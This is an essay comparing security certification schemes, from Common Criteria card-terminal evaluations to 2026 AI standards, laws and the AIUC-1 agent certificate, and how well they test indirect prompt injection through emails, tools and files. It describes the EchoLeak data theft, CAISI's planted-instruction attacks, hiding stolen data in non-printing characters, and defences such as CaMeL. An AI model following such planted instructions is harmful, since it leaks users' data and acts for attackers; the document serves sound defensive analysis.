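The designers of Common Criteria foresaw this and had national authorities license the laboratories. But an authority that disciplines a laboratory also casts doubt on the scheme it runs. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany opposed French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, because they considered the proposals insecure. The French side wrote a protection profile that suited its industry and had a British laboratory evaluate it. According to Anderson, the laboratory knew nothing about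 smartcards, on which the design depended. The British government accepted the result rather than challenge its own licensed laboratory.

If one party guards a system and another pays when it fails, the first won't work hard enough to protect it, a problem known as moral hazard. A shop buys its card terminal from a list that the banks approve, but the terminal also has to protect the customer's PIN. The customer has no say in the threat model, the choice of laboratory or the price of the device.

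### What followed the terminal findings

In November 2007, after tapping the two card terminals, Drimer and colleagues sent a draft of their paper to the manufacturers, Visa, the banks' trade association APACS, and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran Britain's Common Criteria scheme. They later asked which laboratories had evaluated the devices, whether they could see the reports, and whether anyone would withdraw the approvals.

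VeriFone (2008), which by then owned the maker of the Dione terminal, replied that the laboratory's name and report were confidential. It referred questions about the laboratory's accreditation to the Common Criteria authorities and the card industry's standards council, and added, "We are not aware of any failures of the system." It said it would consider supplying new terminals for the researchers to test if their organisation became an accredited laboratory.

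APACS also refused to name the laboratories. It said that disciplining the one that did the Ingenico evaluation was up to the national body that had licensed it, but would not name the country. APACS said it knew of no credible evaluation process that published its reports, but GCHQ told the researchers that publication was a condition of international recognition for certified products.

GCHQ knew nothing about the Ingenico terminal because nobody had submitted it for certification. APACS had itself approved the terminal, using a secret report, and called it "Common Criteria evaluated". GCHQ said it would object only to a false claim that a product was "certified". Few shopkeepers could have known the difference, especially as the official website listed certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products".

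Visa replied on the day the BBC broadcast the attack. Dunn (2008), a senior vice president at Visa, wrote that the paper contained nothing about the devices' security that Visa did not already know. He also said it was unclear how much work the attacks took, and declined to comment further. Neither terminal lost its approval, and if Visa did already know about the weaknesses, it had left its approvals in place before the paper as well. Ingenico did not answer the researchers, but ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes its statement that the attack needed specialist knowledge and could not be reproduced on a large scale.

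The Ingenico terminal therefore had no recognised Common Criteria certificate. The case shows what can happen without government review, when the laboratory's reputation and licence are safe because nobody outside knows its name. It isn't evidence that such review fails to catch lenient evaluations. It is also unclear whether this laboratory was lenient, since the profile may have been impossible to meet.

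The official scheme still deserves some of the blame. According to a University of Cambridge press release (2008), GCHQ had approved the unrealistic profile. GCHQ also let the banks use the Common Criteria name without the checks that gave it value.

The banking industry still oversees terminal approvals in Britain. UK Finance's *Card terminal security and accessibility* explains that the UK has since formed a consortium with German banks, Common.SECC, and extended testing from PIN entry devices to whole payment terminals. Terminals must pass a Common Criteria evaluation, but UK Finance (2024) notes that this covers the platform, not the payment application. Someone may load a different application before the terminal reaches a shop. The consortium offers separate certification for applications.

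### When a certificate becomes evidence

Suppose a thief copies a customer's card and PIN from a tapped terminal and withdraws £500. The bank's records show that someone entered the correct PIN, so the bank may conclude that the customer was careless or took part in the fraud. To recover the money, the customer has to show that a thief could have obtained the PIN in some other way.

Murdoch and colleagues, who had worked on such disputes, say that banks asked courts and adjudicators to rely on certification but frequently withheld the evaluation reports. Without a report, the customer's expert can't check whether the evaluation covered the attack. One of the researchers had seen the banking industry's expert witnesses cite a terminal's certification in court. Anderson adds that a certificate may make a court less willing to order the release of technical documents, so the customer may be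 worse off than if the product had no certificate.

A lenient evaluation may be as useful as a strict one to a bank disputing a card payment with a customer, provided the report stays secret. The bank also has less reason to pay for better cards or terminals if it can pass the loss to the customer. Drimer and colleagues wrote that European customers generally had weaker legal protection than Americans. These accounts date from 2008 to 2012 and come from researchers who dealt with contested cases, so they don't show how often banks won or how courts treat certificates today.

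Anderson and Fuloria blame this shift of liability for a rise of about 50% in British card fraud over three years. The rise only weakly supports their argument, because the fraud had other causes. Drimer and colleagues report that chip cards reduced the use of counterfeit cards within Britain, but that counterfeiting abroad increased by more. Thieves could have exploited the magnetic strip abroad regardless of who bore the losses.

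### What restrains an easy evaluation

Licensing is supposed to stop laboratories from competing to be lenient. But Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its licence, and Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012. Anderson co-wrote both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The absence of revocations is also ambiguous, because an authority might correct a laboratory's mistakes without taking away its licence.

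Authorities can act when a laboratory falls short, as a related American scheme shows. The programme at NIST, the US standards agency, that accredits American Common Criteria laboratories also accredited SysTest Labs to test voting machines. Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008) reports that inspectors found unqualified staff doing some tests. The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, was also concerned that the laboratory had given a manufacturer an inappropriate role in the process.

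NIST suspended SysTest Labs' accreditation on 28 October 2008 (NIST, *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs*, 2008), and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) did the same three days later (EAC, *Suspension of Accreditation*, 2008). In November the EAC approved a plan to correct the problems, and in March 2009 it lifted its suspension (EAC, *EAC Accredited Test Laboratories*). The EAC also forbade a manufacturer from contracting with two laboratories, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to play one against the other. It stopped one certification over a breach of that rule (Route Fifty, *EAC halts certification of e-voting system*, 2007).

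Government review of each report is a second restraint, and the main one missing from the Ingenico case. A reviewer can notice that a laboratory skipped a required test or accepted an implausible security target, but one who only reads the report and doesn't attack the product is less likely to notice an attack the laboratory never considered. The certified chips with the ROCA flaw had been through this review.

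Shapiro, the critic of the Windows 2000 certificate, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that vendors still shopped around, negotiating with evaluators and going to a second one if the first refused their terms. "This is not hypothetical," he said. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, claimed that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Neither Shapiro nor Paller gave figures.

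The US rule of exact conformance to a shared profile limits what a vendor can gain by shopping around, because the vendor can't drop an awkward requirement and its competitors face the same list. A laboratory can still test that list more or less thoroughly, and the people who write the profile now choose the threats. Vendors may influence that choice too. Anderson and Fuloria say that vendors in effect wrote the American standards for high-security locks, which left out bumping. The argument for exact conformance is sound within these limits, but it rests more on reasoning than on measurements of how laboratories behaved before and after the rule.

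Janovsky and colleagues found correlations between stricter requirements and less severe vulnerabilities, which is some evidence that evaluations have value. These correlations can't show whether the same laboratories would have been stricter if someone else had paid them.

A return to state-run testing would also have drawbacks. Under the Orange Book, a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process, and commercial buyers did not want the outdated products that came out of it. The market stayed small and prices high. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for using commercial laboratories.

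Governments' interests can also differ from those of a system's users. Anderson describes trials of encryption software for Britain's National Health Service, in which GCHQ favoured products that would let a third party recover the keys. A Danish product without this feature cost £3,000 and worked. A British contractor charged £100,000 for a product with the feature and delivered nothing usable. A company with an evaluation licence then reported the reverse, and Anderson doesn't know whether GCHQ told the company what to write. This is one critic's account, but it shows why state control of the laboratory isn't enough.

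### Testing for the people who lose

Anderson and Fuloria recommend that whoever bears the loss should drive certification. They think this could work for industrial control systems, because the owner of a power plant pays for the damage if an attacker shuts it down and knows enough to question a vendor. Shell, for example, had agreed to press for one private company's security certificate in its purchasing requirements. Anderson and Fuloria also argue against central regulation in this field. ABB, which makes control systems, funded Fuloria's research, though their reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on that.

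Large buyers can also punish a supplier directly by dropping a bad product. In 2006 Shell withdrew chip-card terminals from its British fuel stations after a fraud that involved tampering, and their supplier sold its terminal business. Bank customers don't have this power, and neither do people whose messages pass through a company's AI agent, regardless of who pays the agent's assessor.

Outside researchers can represent such people but rarely do. Drimer and colleagues counted more than 200 types of PIN entry device on sale in Europe and described their study as the first open evaluation of any of them. Shopkeepers who helped the researchers feared retaliation from their banks.

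The researchers therefore proposed a reward of $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4 for anyone who finds and responsibly reports a vulnerability in an evaluated product that the public has to rely on. The body that licenses the laboratory would pay, giving it a financial reason to discipline the laboratory for careless evaluations.

Paying a reward for each bug would suit a card terminal better than an operating system. In Anderson's simplified model, a defender finds 10,000 bugs a year in a large operating system. If each one earned the $100,000 EAL4 reward, the licensing body would owe $1 billion a year.

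## What AI standards, laws and certificates now cover

Most of the standards and laws that apply to AI in December 2026 do not require anyone to test whether planted content can hijack a system. Some cover how a company manages its AI, and others cover disasters that a very capable model might cause. AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for AI agents, comes closest to requiring such tests, but the vendor decides which agent to submit.

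### What applies in December 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for AI management systems. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes such a system as the policies, objectives and processes an organisation sets up to develop or use AI responsibly. Accredited bodies certify companies against the standard.

The EU's AI Act is in force, but its requirements take effect in stages. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone this requirement until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

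CEN-CENELEC published prEN 18282, a draft cybersecurity standard to accompany Article 15, in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If the European Commission formally adopts it as a "harmonised" standard, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the draft as not harmonised. The German entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of public comment.

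The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a European standard that national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt. It is also voluntary, and Estonia's catalogue entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation.

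Three US states have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The Illinois law's main addition, an annual independent audit, starts only in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

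At the federal level, NIST publishes guidance on managing AI risks but does not certify anyone against it. CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests agents as research.

AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the American start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is now on sale. Its July 2026 edition accompanies *Response to Consultation*, which AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

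### The same questions for each scheme

The table compares what each scheme covers and who does the checking. "Effort" means how hard testers must try, which Common Criteria expresses as attack potential.

| Scheme | What is assessed | Attacker | Indirect injection and tools | Tests and effort | What triggers reassessment | Who chooses and pays the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | None specified | Not named | Audit of management; no attack tests required | Regular audits | The company |
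| AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk AI system | Unauthorised third parties | Not named, though the wording could cover injection | Measures that suit the risk; no set effort | A substantial modification | Usually no outside assessor |
| prEN 18282, draft | A high-risk AI system | Unauthorised third parties | Defines indirect injection | Adversarial and red-team tests | Set points in the system's life cycle | As for Article 15 |
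| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | People who misuse or steal the model | Relevant only if it adds to a listed risk | Model evaluations, often with outside evaluators | Changes that could raise the risk | The developer |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Anyone who manipulates a model's input | Indirect injection in the introduction only; limits on permissions | Security tests required; no set effort | New settings, for threat analysis; major updates, for advised retests | The developer or operator |
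| CAISI's agent tests | Agents in simulated workplaces | An outsider who plants instructions | Injection through data that tools return | New attacks, up to 25 attempts each | None, since this is research | The US government |
| AIUC-1 | An agent and its surrounding system | People using injection, jailbreaks or malicious tool calls | Names prompt injection and tool calls | Tests every quarter; no set number of attempts | Quarterly tests and annual audits | The vendor chooses the auditor; AIUC runs the tests |
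| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A large developer and its most capable models | People who misuse or steal the model | Not named | The developer's own risk assessments | A new or substantially changed model | The developer, if it uses one |
| SB 315 | A large developer | Similar to California's law | Similar to California's law | Independent audit from 2028 | Every year | An independent auditor |

None of these schemes has an equivalent of attack potential. A buyer can learn that someone tested a system, but not whether it would withstand an amateur or an expert with a month to attack it. This matters because attacks in CAISI's tests succeeded more often when the testers could repeat them.

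### Copilot's certificate and EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while it was vulnerable to EchoLeak, an attack that could steal data through a single email, and it held the certificate when the flaw became public. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Bell (2025) announced the certificate on 25 March in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. Microsoft did not finish fixing the flaw until May, and the two companies disclosed it on 11 June.

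The certificate can still be accurate. According to Bell, it confirms that an independent body validated Microsoft's use of the framework and capabilities needed "to effectively manage risks and opportunities" in developing, deploying and operating Copilot. In the announcement, Bell does not claim that Copilot resists prompt injection or any other attack. A company can manage risks competently and still release a product with a serious flaw. Good management includes repairing such flaws, and Microsoft repaired this one, although it took about four months.

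The auditor examined the management system behind Copilot, but the announcement's title describes Copilot as achieving the certification, which could easily suggest that the product itself had passed a test. Bell also tells customers that using "certified AI services" will help with their own compliance. Microsoft's overview is more careful, explaining that a customer seeking certification for its own use of Copilot can draw on Microsoft's certificate but must hire an assessor to examine its own controls and Copilot setup.

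Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the auditor has since recertified Copilot for a second year, again finding no failures to meet the standard and nothing to improve. The audit covered governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management. Microsoft has also had to fix more flaws that exposed information through Copilot. Copilot can have such flaws and still pass because auditors look for failures in how Microsoft manages AI, and a flaw in the product is not necessarily one.

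Unlike Copilot's certificate, the Windows 2000 certificate covered security claims that a laboratory had tested, but the assumptions behind those claims left out attackers on the internet. Copilot's certificate includes no claims about attackers, so it covers no attack surface and gives a buyer no evidence that Copilot resists prompt injection. Stricter audits under ISO/IEC 42001 would not fix this, because the buyer needs a different kind of evidence.

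### Europe's requirements for AI systems

ETSI's standard covers security and applies to AI systems as well as companies, so it could in principle fill that gap. It has 13 principles, each divided into provisions. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and much of what matters for agents is only recommended.

The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but none of the provisions mentions it. The provision on threat modelling recommends that developers and operators consider attacks specific to AI, and gives three examples:

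- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model;
- model inversion, in which an attacker works out sensitive training data from the model's answers;
- membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data.

All three concern training data. Someone who hijacks an agent with an email doesn't need to alter the training data or learn anything about it.

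A broader provision requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand "adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines these as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which would include a planted instruction. One assessor could therefore insist on tests of indirect injection, while another could accept a system tested only against hostile users. One recommendation points towards the second reading. It advises developers to check that a model's outputs don't give operators or end-users unintended influence over the system, but the sender of a malicious email is neither.

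The provision on permissions is more useful. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs when it interacts with other systems or data sources, and to assess the risks. Cline's maintainers would have had trouble meeting this requirement because their agent, whose job was to answer bug reports, could run commands on a machine.

Developers must also tell operators about any AI security threat they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. Users would learn more from such a warning than from most certificates. Nobody yet knows how to prevent prompt injection completely, so the duty to warn should apply to almost every agent that reads outside content.

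ETSI requires security testing before release, but only recommends using independent testers and testing again after a major update. When someone adds or changes a setting, the developer or operator must analyse the threats again. If a company connects its file store to an assistant, for instance, this rule would probably require the developer or operator to consider hostile files, but not to test the assistant with them.

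Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, a description that fits the sender of a malicious email. The article also lists attacks that a provider's measures must address where appropriate: data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components used in training, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Indirect prompt injection isn't on the list, though it could count as an input designed to make the model err.

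CEN-CENELEC's draft standard defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, and describes the indirect kind as instructions that arrive through sources such as documents, web content or retrieved information. An assessor using the draft could not plausibly claim that prompt injection means only what a user types.

It is less clear how this attack fits into the rest of the draft. The draft defines an adversarial example as a normal input with a small change, such as faint noise added to a picture, and a paragraph of instructions in an email is not a small change. Its definition of data poisoning is broader and includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while running, so it could cover a malicious file in a company's knowledge base. Its examples of confidentiality attacks concern training data, the model's parameters and its system prompt, but not the user's own emails and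 files, which EchoLeak put at risk.

The draft also gives these threats unequal space. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and does the same for several other attacks. Threats to generative AI, which most agents use, get one undivided clause of about a page. A provider will therefore find more detailed instructions about corrupted training data than about hostile emails. A short clause can still contain a strict requirement, and the draft also provides for adversarial tests, red-team tests and acceptance criteria.

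The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional ones to other standards. EchoLeak combined both kinds. The model followed an instruction in an email, which is an AI problem, but the data would have left through an incomplete link filter and an approved Teams address, which are ordinary software problems. If one assessor examined the model and another the web page, each might reasonably pass their part. But CEN-CENELEC says companies should use the draft together with other standards, and a red-team test of the whole system might find the full attack.

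Article 15 won't cover many agents even once it applies. The recruiter's system that David C described, in which a candidate hides an instruction in a CV, is high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job. An ordinary office assistant usually isn't high-risk, even if it reads messages from strangers and can open every file its user can. A provider may choose to apply the draft standard to such an assistant, but the Act doesn't require it.

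### A certificate made for agents

AIUC-1 starts from the system that a customer will use. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment of the underlying model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". It added that a provider's certificates do not show that a particular bank has set up its agent safely. Both statements fit the evidence from EchoLeak and Cline, where the damage depended on the software and permissions around the model.

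AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, and three groups of them matter most for attacks through content and tools.

Testers run adversarial tests at least once a quarter, trying prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls. The company must then assign someone to fix the problems the testers find.

Outside testers check the agent's tool calls at least every quarter to see whether it can be made to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its purpose.

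The vendor restricts the agent to approved functions and services, caps the number or size of its transactions, and records its tool calls.

This is far more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or the state laws. An agent that passed would have been tested against some of the attacks that the other schemes omit.

The requirement for adversarial tests names prompt injection but doesn't separate the direct and indirect kinds or list the channels to test. A tester could satisfy the wording by typing hostile prompts into a chat box, without ever sending the agent an email. AIUC clearly knows about the other channels, since its advice to the Financial Stability Board mentions "manipulation through external content or memory", but this is advice to banks and not part of the testing requirement.

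AIUC-1 also divides its measures into those a company "should" take and those it "may" take. The "may" group includes watching for unauthorised changes to tool descriptions after approval and asking a person to approve sensitive actions. A certified agent could therefore lack the defence most relevant to Microsoft's finance team example, in which an approved tool later acquired a malicious description. The vendor would still have to limit which services the agent can reach, but the tool in that example had been approved.

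The testing requirement doesn't set a number of attempts or a pass mark either. If a tester makes 30 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. A buyer who hears only that no attack succeeded can't tell this result from one based on 3,000 attempts. A vendor that releases weekly updates would also release about 13 of them between quarterly tests.

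The vendor also has a lot of freedom to choose what the audit covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify, including its tools and data flows. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A company with a cautious customer-service agent and a powerful coding agent could certify only the first and advertise the certificate for both.

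BSI, one of the firms that audit for AIUC's scheme, advertises the certificate in broader terms than AIUC does. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the certificate helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC wrote that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. The Windows 2000 certificate was simplified in much the same way in 2002, but by trade journalists rather than an auditor.

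AIUC-1 could certify the wrong attack surface, while ISO/IEC 42001 could not, because only AIUC-1 includes a claim about attacks. Whether a particular AIUC-1 certificate covers the wrong surface depends on the tests behind it. Buyers can ask for the latest quarterly results, as Zeltser recommends, and check whether the testers planted attacks in the content the agent reads.

### What the laws for large developers examine

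California's SB 53 was written for a different danger. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk" from their most capable models. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

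- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

A hijacked agent could fall under the second or third of these, but only if the harm were enormous. The altered version of Cline had about 4,000 downloads, so it would have had to cause more than $250,000 of property damage per download to pass $1 billion. EchoLeak, which nobody is known to have exploited, would fall far short of that amount.

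The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering. This requirement covers the developer's own property and doesn't extend to things like a customer's mailbox.

A developer covered by California's law must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part, before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. It must also review its plan for catastrophes every year. The law therefore covers whether a developer has such a plan and follows it. Nothing in the law implies that an agent will ignore instructions in a malicious email, so buyers who want to know that have to look elsewhere.

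New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The main difference The Paypers reports is the deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster says is the first such requirement in any state. Its value will depend on the kind of audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes two kinds of assessment. Confirmatory assessments check how a developer carried out its own assessments and whether its conclusions are sound, while robustness assessments use independent methods. A confirmatory audit could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, but it probably wouldn't reveal a channel the developer had never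 thought to test.

The EU's code of practice has a similar focus. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must assess their most capable models for four main risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also guard the models against theft. The code is stricter than California's law about outside evaluation. It generally requires independent evaluators unless the developer can show that the model is similar to one already found safe, or cannot find anyone qualified. But these evaluators still assess the model before a customer chooses which tools and permissions to give it.

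These rules are meant to prevent mass casualties, and most agents that leak a mailbox won't cause any, so it would be unfair to say the rules protect the wrong attack surface. But it would be a mistake to treat compliance with them as evidence of how well an agent resists everyday attacks.

### Who assesses AI systems, and who pays

For most high-risk systems, the AI Act lets the provider assess its own compliance, whereas vendors under Common Criteria had to persuade a laboratory. The Act requires outside assessors mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and even there a provider that follows harmonised standards can often assess itself. A provider that makes a substantial modification must repeat the assessment, but usually does so itself.

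Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company chooses and pays a certification body, which another organisation accredits. Mastermind, a firm accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued Copilot's certificate. This arrangement resembles the vendor-paid one that Anderson criticised, so the second clean audit in a row is hard to interpret. It might mean that Microsoft manages AI very well or that the auditor asked easy questions. Customers can read the audit report on Microsoft's website, whereas British bank customers could not read the reports on card terminals.

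Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses an auditor to examine documents and other evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The vendor can't shop around for easier tests, so it can only look for an easier auditor. But AIUC also wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and sells insurance that vendors can get once certified. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings.

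AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is a serious argument, and close to Anderson and Fuloria's advice that whoever bears the loss should drive certification. But it works only if the losses are large enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor would pay AIUC $60,000 a year in fees and premiums, but would leave rather than repair a weakness in its agent. AIUC earns more by passing the agent if the weakness adds $20,000 a year to expected claims, but does better to insist on the repair if it adds $80,000. The same comparison applies to any insurer that also certifies.

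Insurance also covers only losses that lead to claims. If a hijacked assistant leaks the private messages of someone who wrote to the company, and that person never finds out, the vendor and the insurer may pay nothing.

AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of companies held certificates based on the same quarterly tests, one attack that the tests missed might work against many of them.

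Developers of the largest models mostly decide when to bring in outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum says they may do so at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This discretion also lets a developer decide which questions the assessors can ask, although the developer does know its own model best. Illinois will limit this discretion in 2028.

CAISI is the exception, because a government pays for its work and its staff choose the attacks. It spent several days fixing faults in the AgentDojo benchmark and added three new kinds of attack. These use planted instructions to get an agent to run an untrusted program, send out large amounts of a user's data, or write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is meeting that day. CAISI frequently got the agent to follow the instructions in all three. It does not issue certificates, but it has published the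 improved tests for anyone to use, including companies that issue them.

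## How a certificate could cover indirect and tool channels

AIUC-1 requires tests for prompt injection but doesn't list the channels testers must use for their attacks. A better certificate for an agent would start with that list and, for each channel, make a claim that a tester could disprove.

### A short public document

After breaking the two card terminals, Drimer and colleagues proposed a short architecture document, which could hold these claims and the threats behind them. They want the document to be public if the public has to rely on the system. They expect flaws to become more likely once it exceeds a few pages, because engineers who must also worry about cost, looks and reliability won't faithfully follow a long set of security rules.

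A hypothetical assistant for one employee has one tool that searches the mailbox, one that reads and edits the calendar, and one that sends email. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar assistant in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They point out that its user has nothing to gain by attacking it, because the user can already read everything it can. The likely attackers are outsiders who want to steal information, send messages in the user's name or hide messages from the user. The vendor's document could contain this table.

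| Channel | Who can write to it | What is at risk | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the user's address | Private messages | The email tool sends only to addresses that the user typed or approved | One message to another address |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who knows the user's address | The user's appointments | The calendar tool changes or deletes events only with the user's approval | One event changed or deleted without approval |
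| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tools | Everything the tools can reach | A tool with an altered description stays off until an administrator approves it | One call to an altered tool |
| The assistant's replies | Anyone whose planted instruction the model follows | Private messages | The reply window shows no outside images or links | One outside image or link, in any format |
| Saved notes | Nobody, because the assistant keeps none | Later sessions | No text passes from one session to the next | A planted phrase that reappears in a later session |

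These claims are about what the assistant's software allows, not how well its model resists hostile text, so a single counterexample can refute any of them.

The document should also list what the vendor does not claim to prevent. A hostile email could still make a summary false or exploit a reply that the user asked for. If the user tells the assistant to reply to the attacker's email, the attacker's address is approved, and a planted instruction could add confidential information to the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the attacker could have the assistant encode this information in non-printing characters, which the user wouldn't see when checking the text.

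This document would take little work for three tools. The work grows with the number of options because the document has to cover every relevant combination. If customers can switch each tool on or off, three tools give 2³ = 8 combinations and ten give 1,024. The researchers think it helps to make this complexity visible because it gives engineers an argument against adding more options.

The main limit is that the writer may miss a channel. Microsoft might not have thought to list the Teams address that could have carried data out in EchoLeak. Publishing the document at least gives outsiders a chance to notice missing channels.

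### Certifying each installation

A public document describes the assistant as the vendor designed it, but a customer may connect a fourth tool or give it access to a shared mailbox. In 1970 Ware's task force divided certification into three types, which would deal with such changes:

- **Design certification** checks the safeguards before and during construction. The task force wanted a team independent of the system's designers, maintainers and users to do this, and to write the tests for later inspections.
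- **Installation certification** checks the safeguards again where the organisation uses the system, along with its procedures.
- **Recertification** repeats some of the checks periodically, after a malfunction, and after maintenance or modification.

For the email assistant, a laboratory would examine the code that blocks unapproved recipients and write tests for customers. An inspector at each company would then check which tools and mailboxes the administrator had connected, and run the tests there. After a model update or a new connection, the company would rerun the relevant tests.

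Ware's task force expected the people in charge to adjust the interval between recertifications as they gained confidence in the system. It also wanted them to report every change in hardware or software to the certifying authority, which could demand new tests if the change was large enough. Where the information was sensitive enough, some tests would be unannounced, including deliberate attempts to break in. The task force also counted automatic self-tests, which might run every few milliseconds, as a kind of recertification. Only automatic checks are fast enough for an agent whose tool descriptions can change at any moment.

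Murdoch and colleagues would also have products recertified when criminals become more capable. For an agent, that could mean new tests whenever someone publishes a new type of injection attack.

Inspecting installations would be expensive. At two days per customer, one inspector would need about nine years to visit 1,000 customers. Most companies would probably have to run the laboratory's tests themselves, with outside inspectors visiting only those whose agents could do the most harm. Self-testing would catch honest mistakes, such as a forgotten connection, but a company that wanted to keep a risky tool could ignore the result.

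### Limits that the model cannot override

The claim about recipients depends on the code that blocks unapproved addresses, not on how often the model resists hostile emails. A laboratory can read that code and check that every outgoing message passes through it.

David C recommends limits of this kind and repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search an employee's mailbox, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

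Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a similar principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to varying degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Mislead it through the user's own prompt, but only into another action on the list |
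| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
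| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Mislead the model before the deletion |

A fixed list of tools can still leave an attacker many options. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

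### How CaMeL works

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, which adds controls on data to the dual-LLM design. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain its parts in *CaMeLoT* (2026). Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in recent messages and tell him that a meeting is at three.

1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the messages, writes a short program to fetch the messages, extract Bob's address and send the text.
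2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter tags the address with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the text, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

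An attacker's message could give a false address for Bob. The message couldn't add a step to the program, but without a suitable policy the program would send the attacker the message meant for Bob. A policy that blocks any address taken from an untrusted message would prevent this. It would also block Bob's real address if that came from an untrusted message, so the user would have to approve it.

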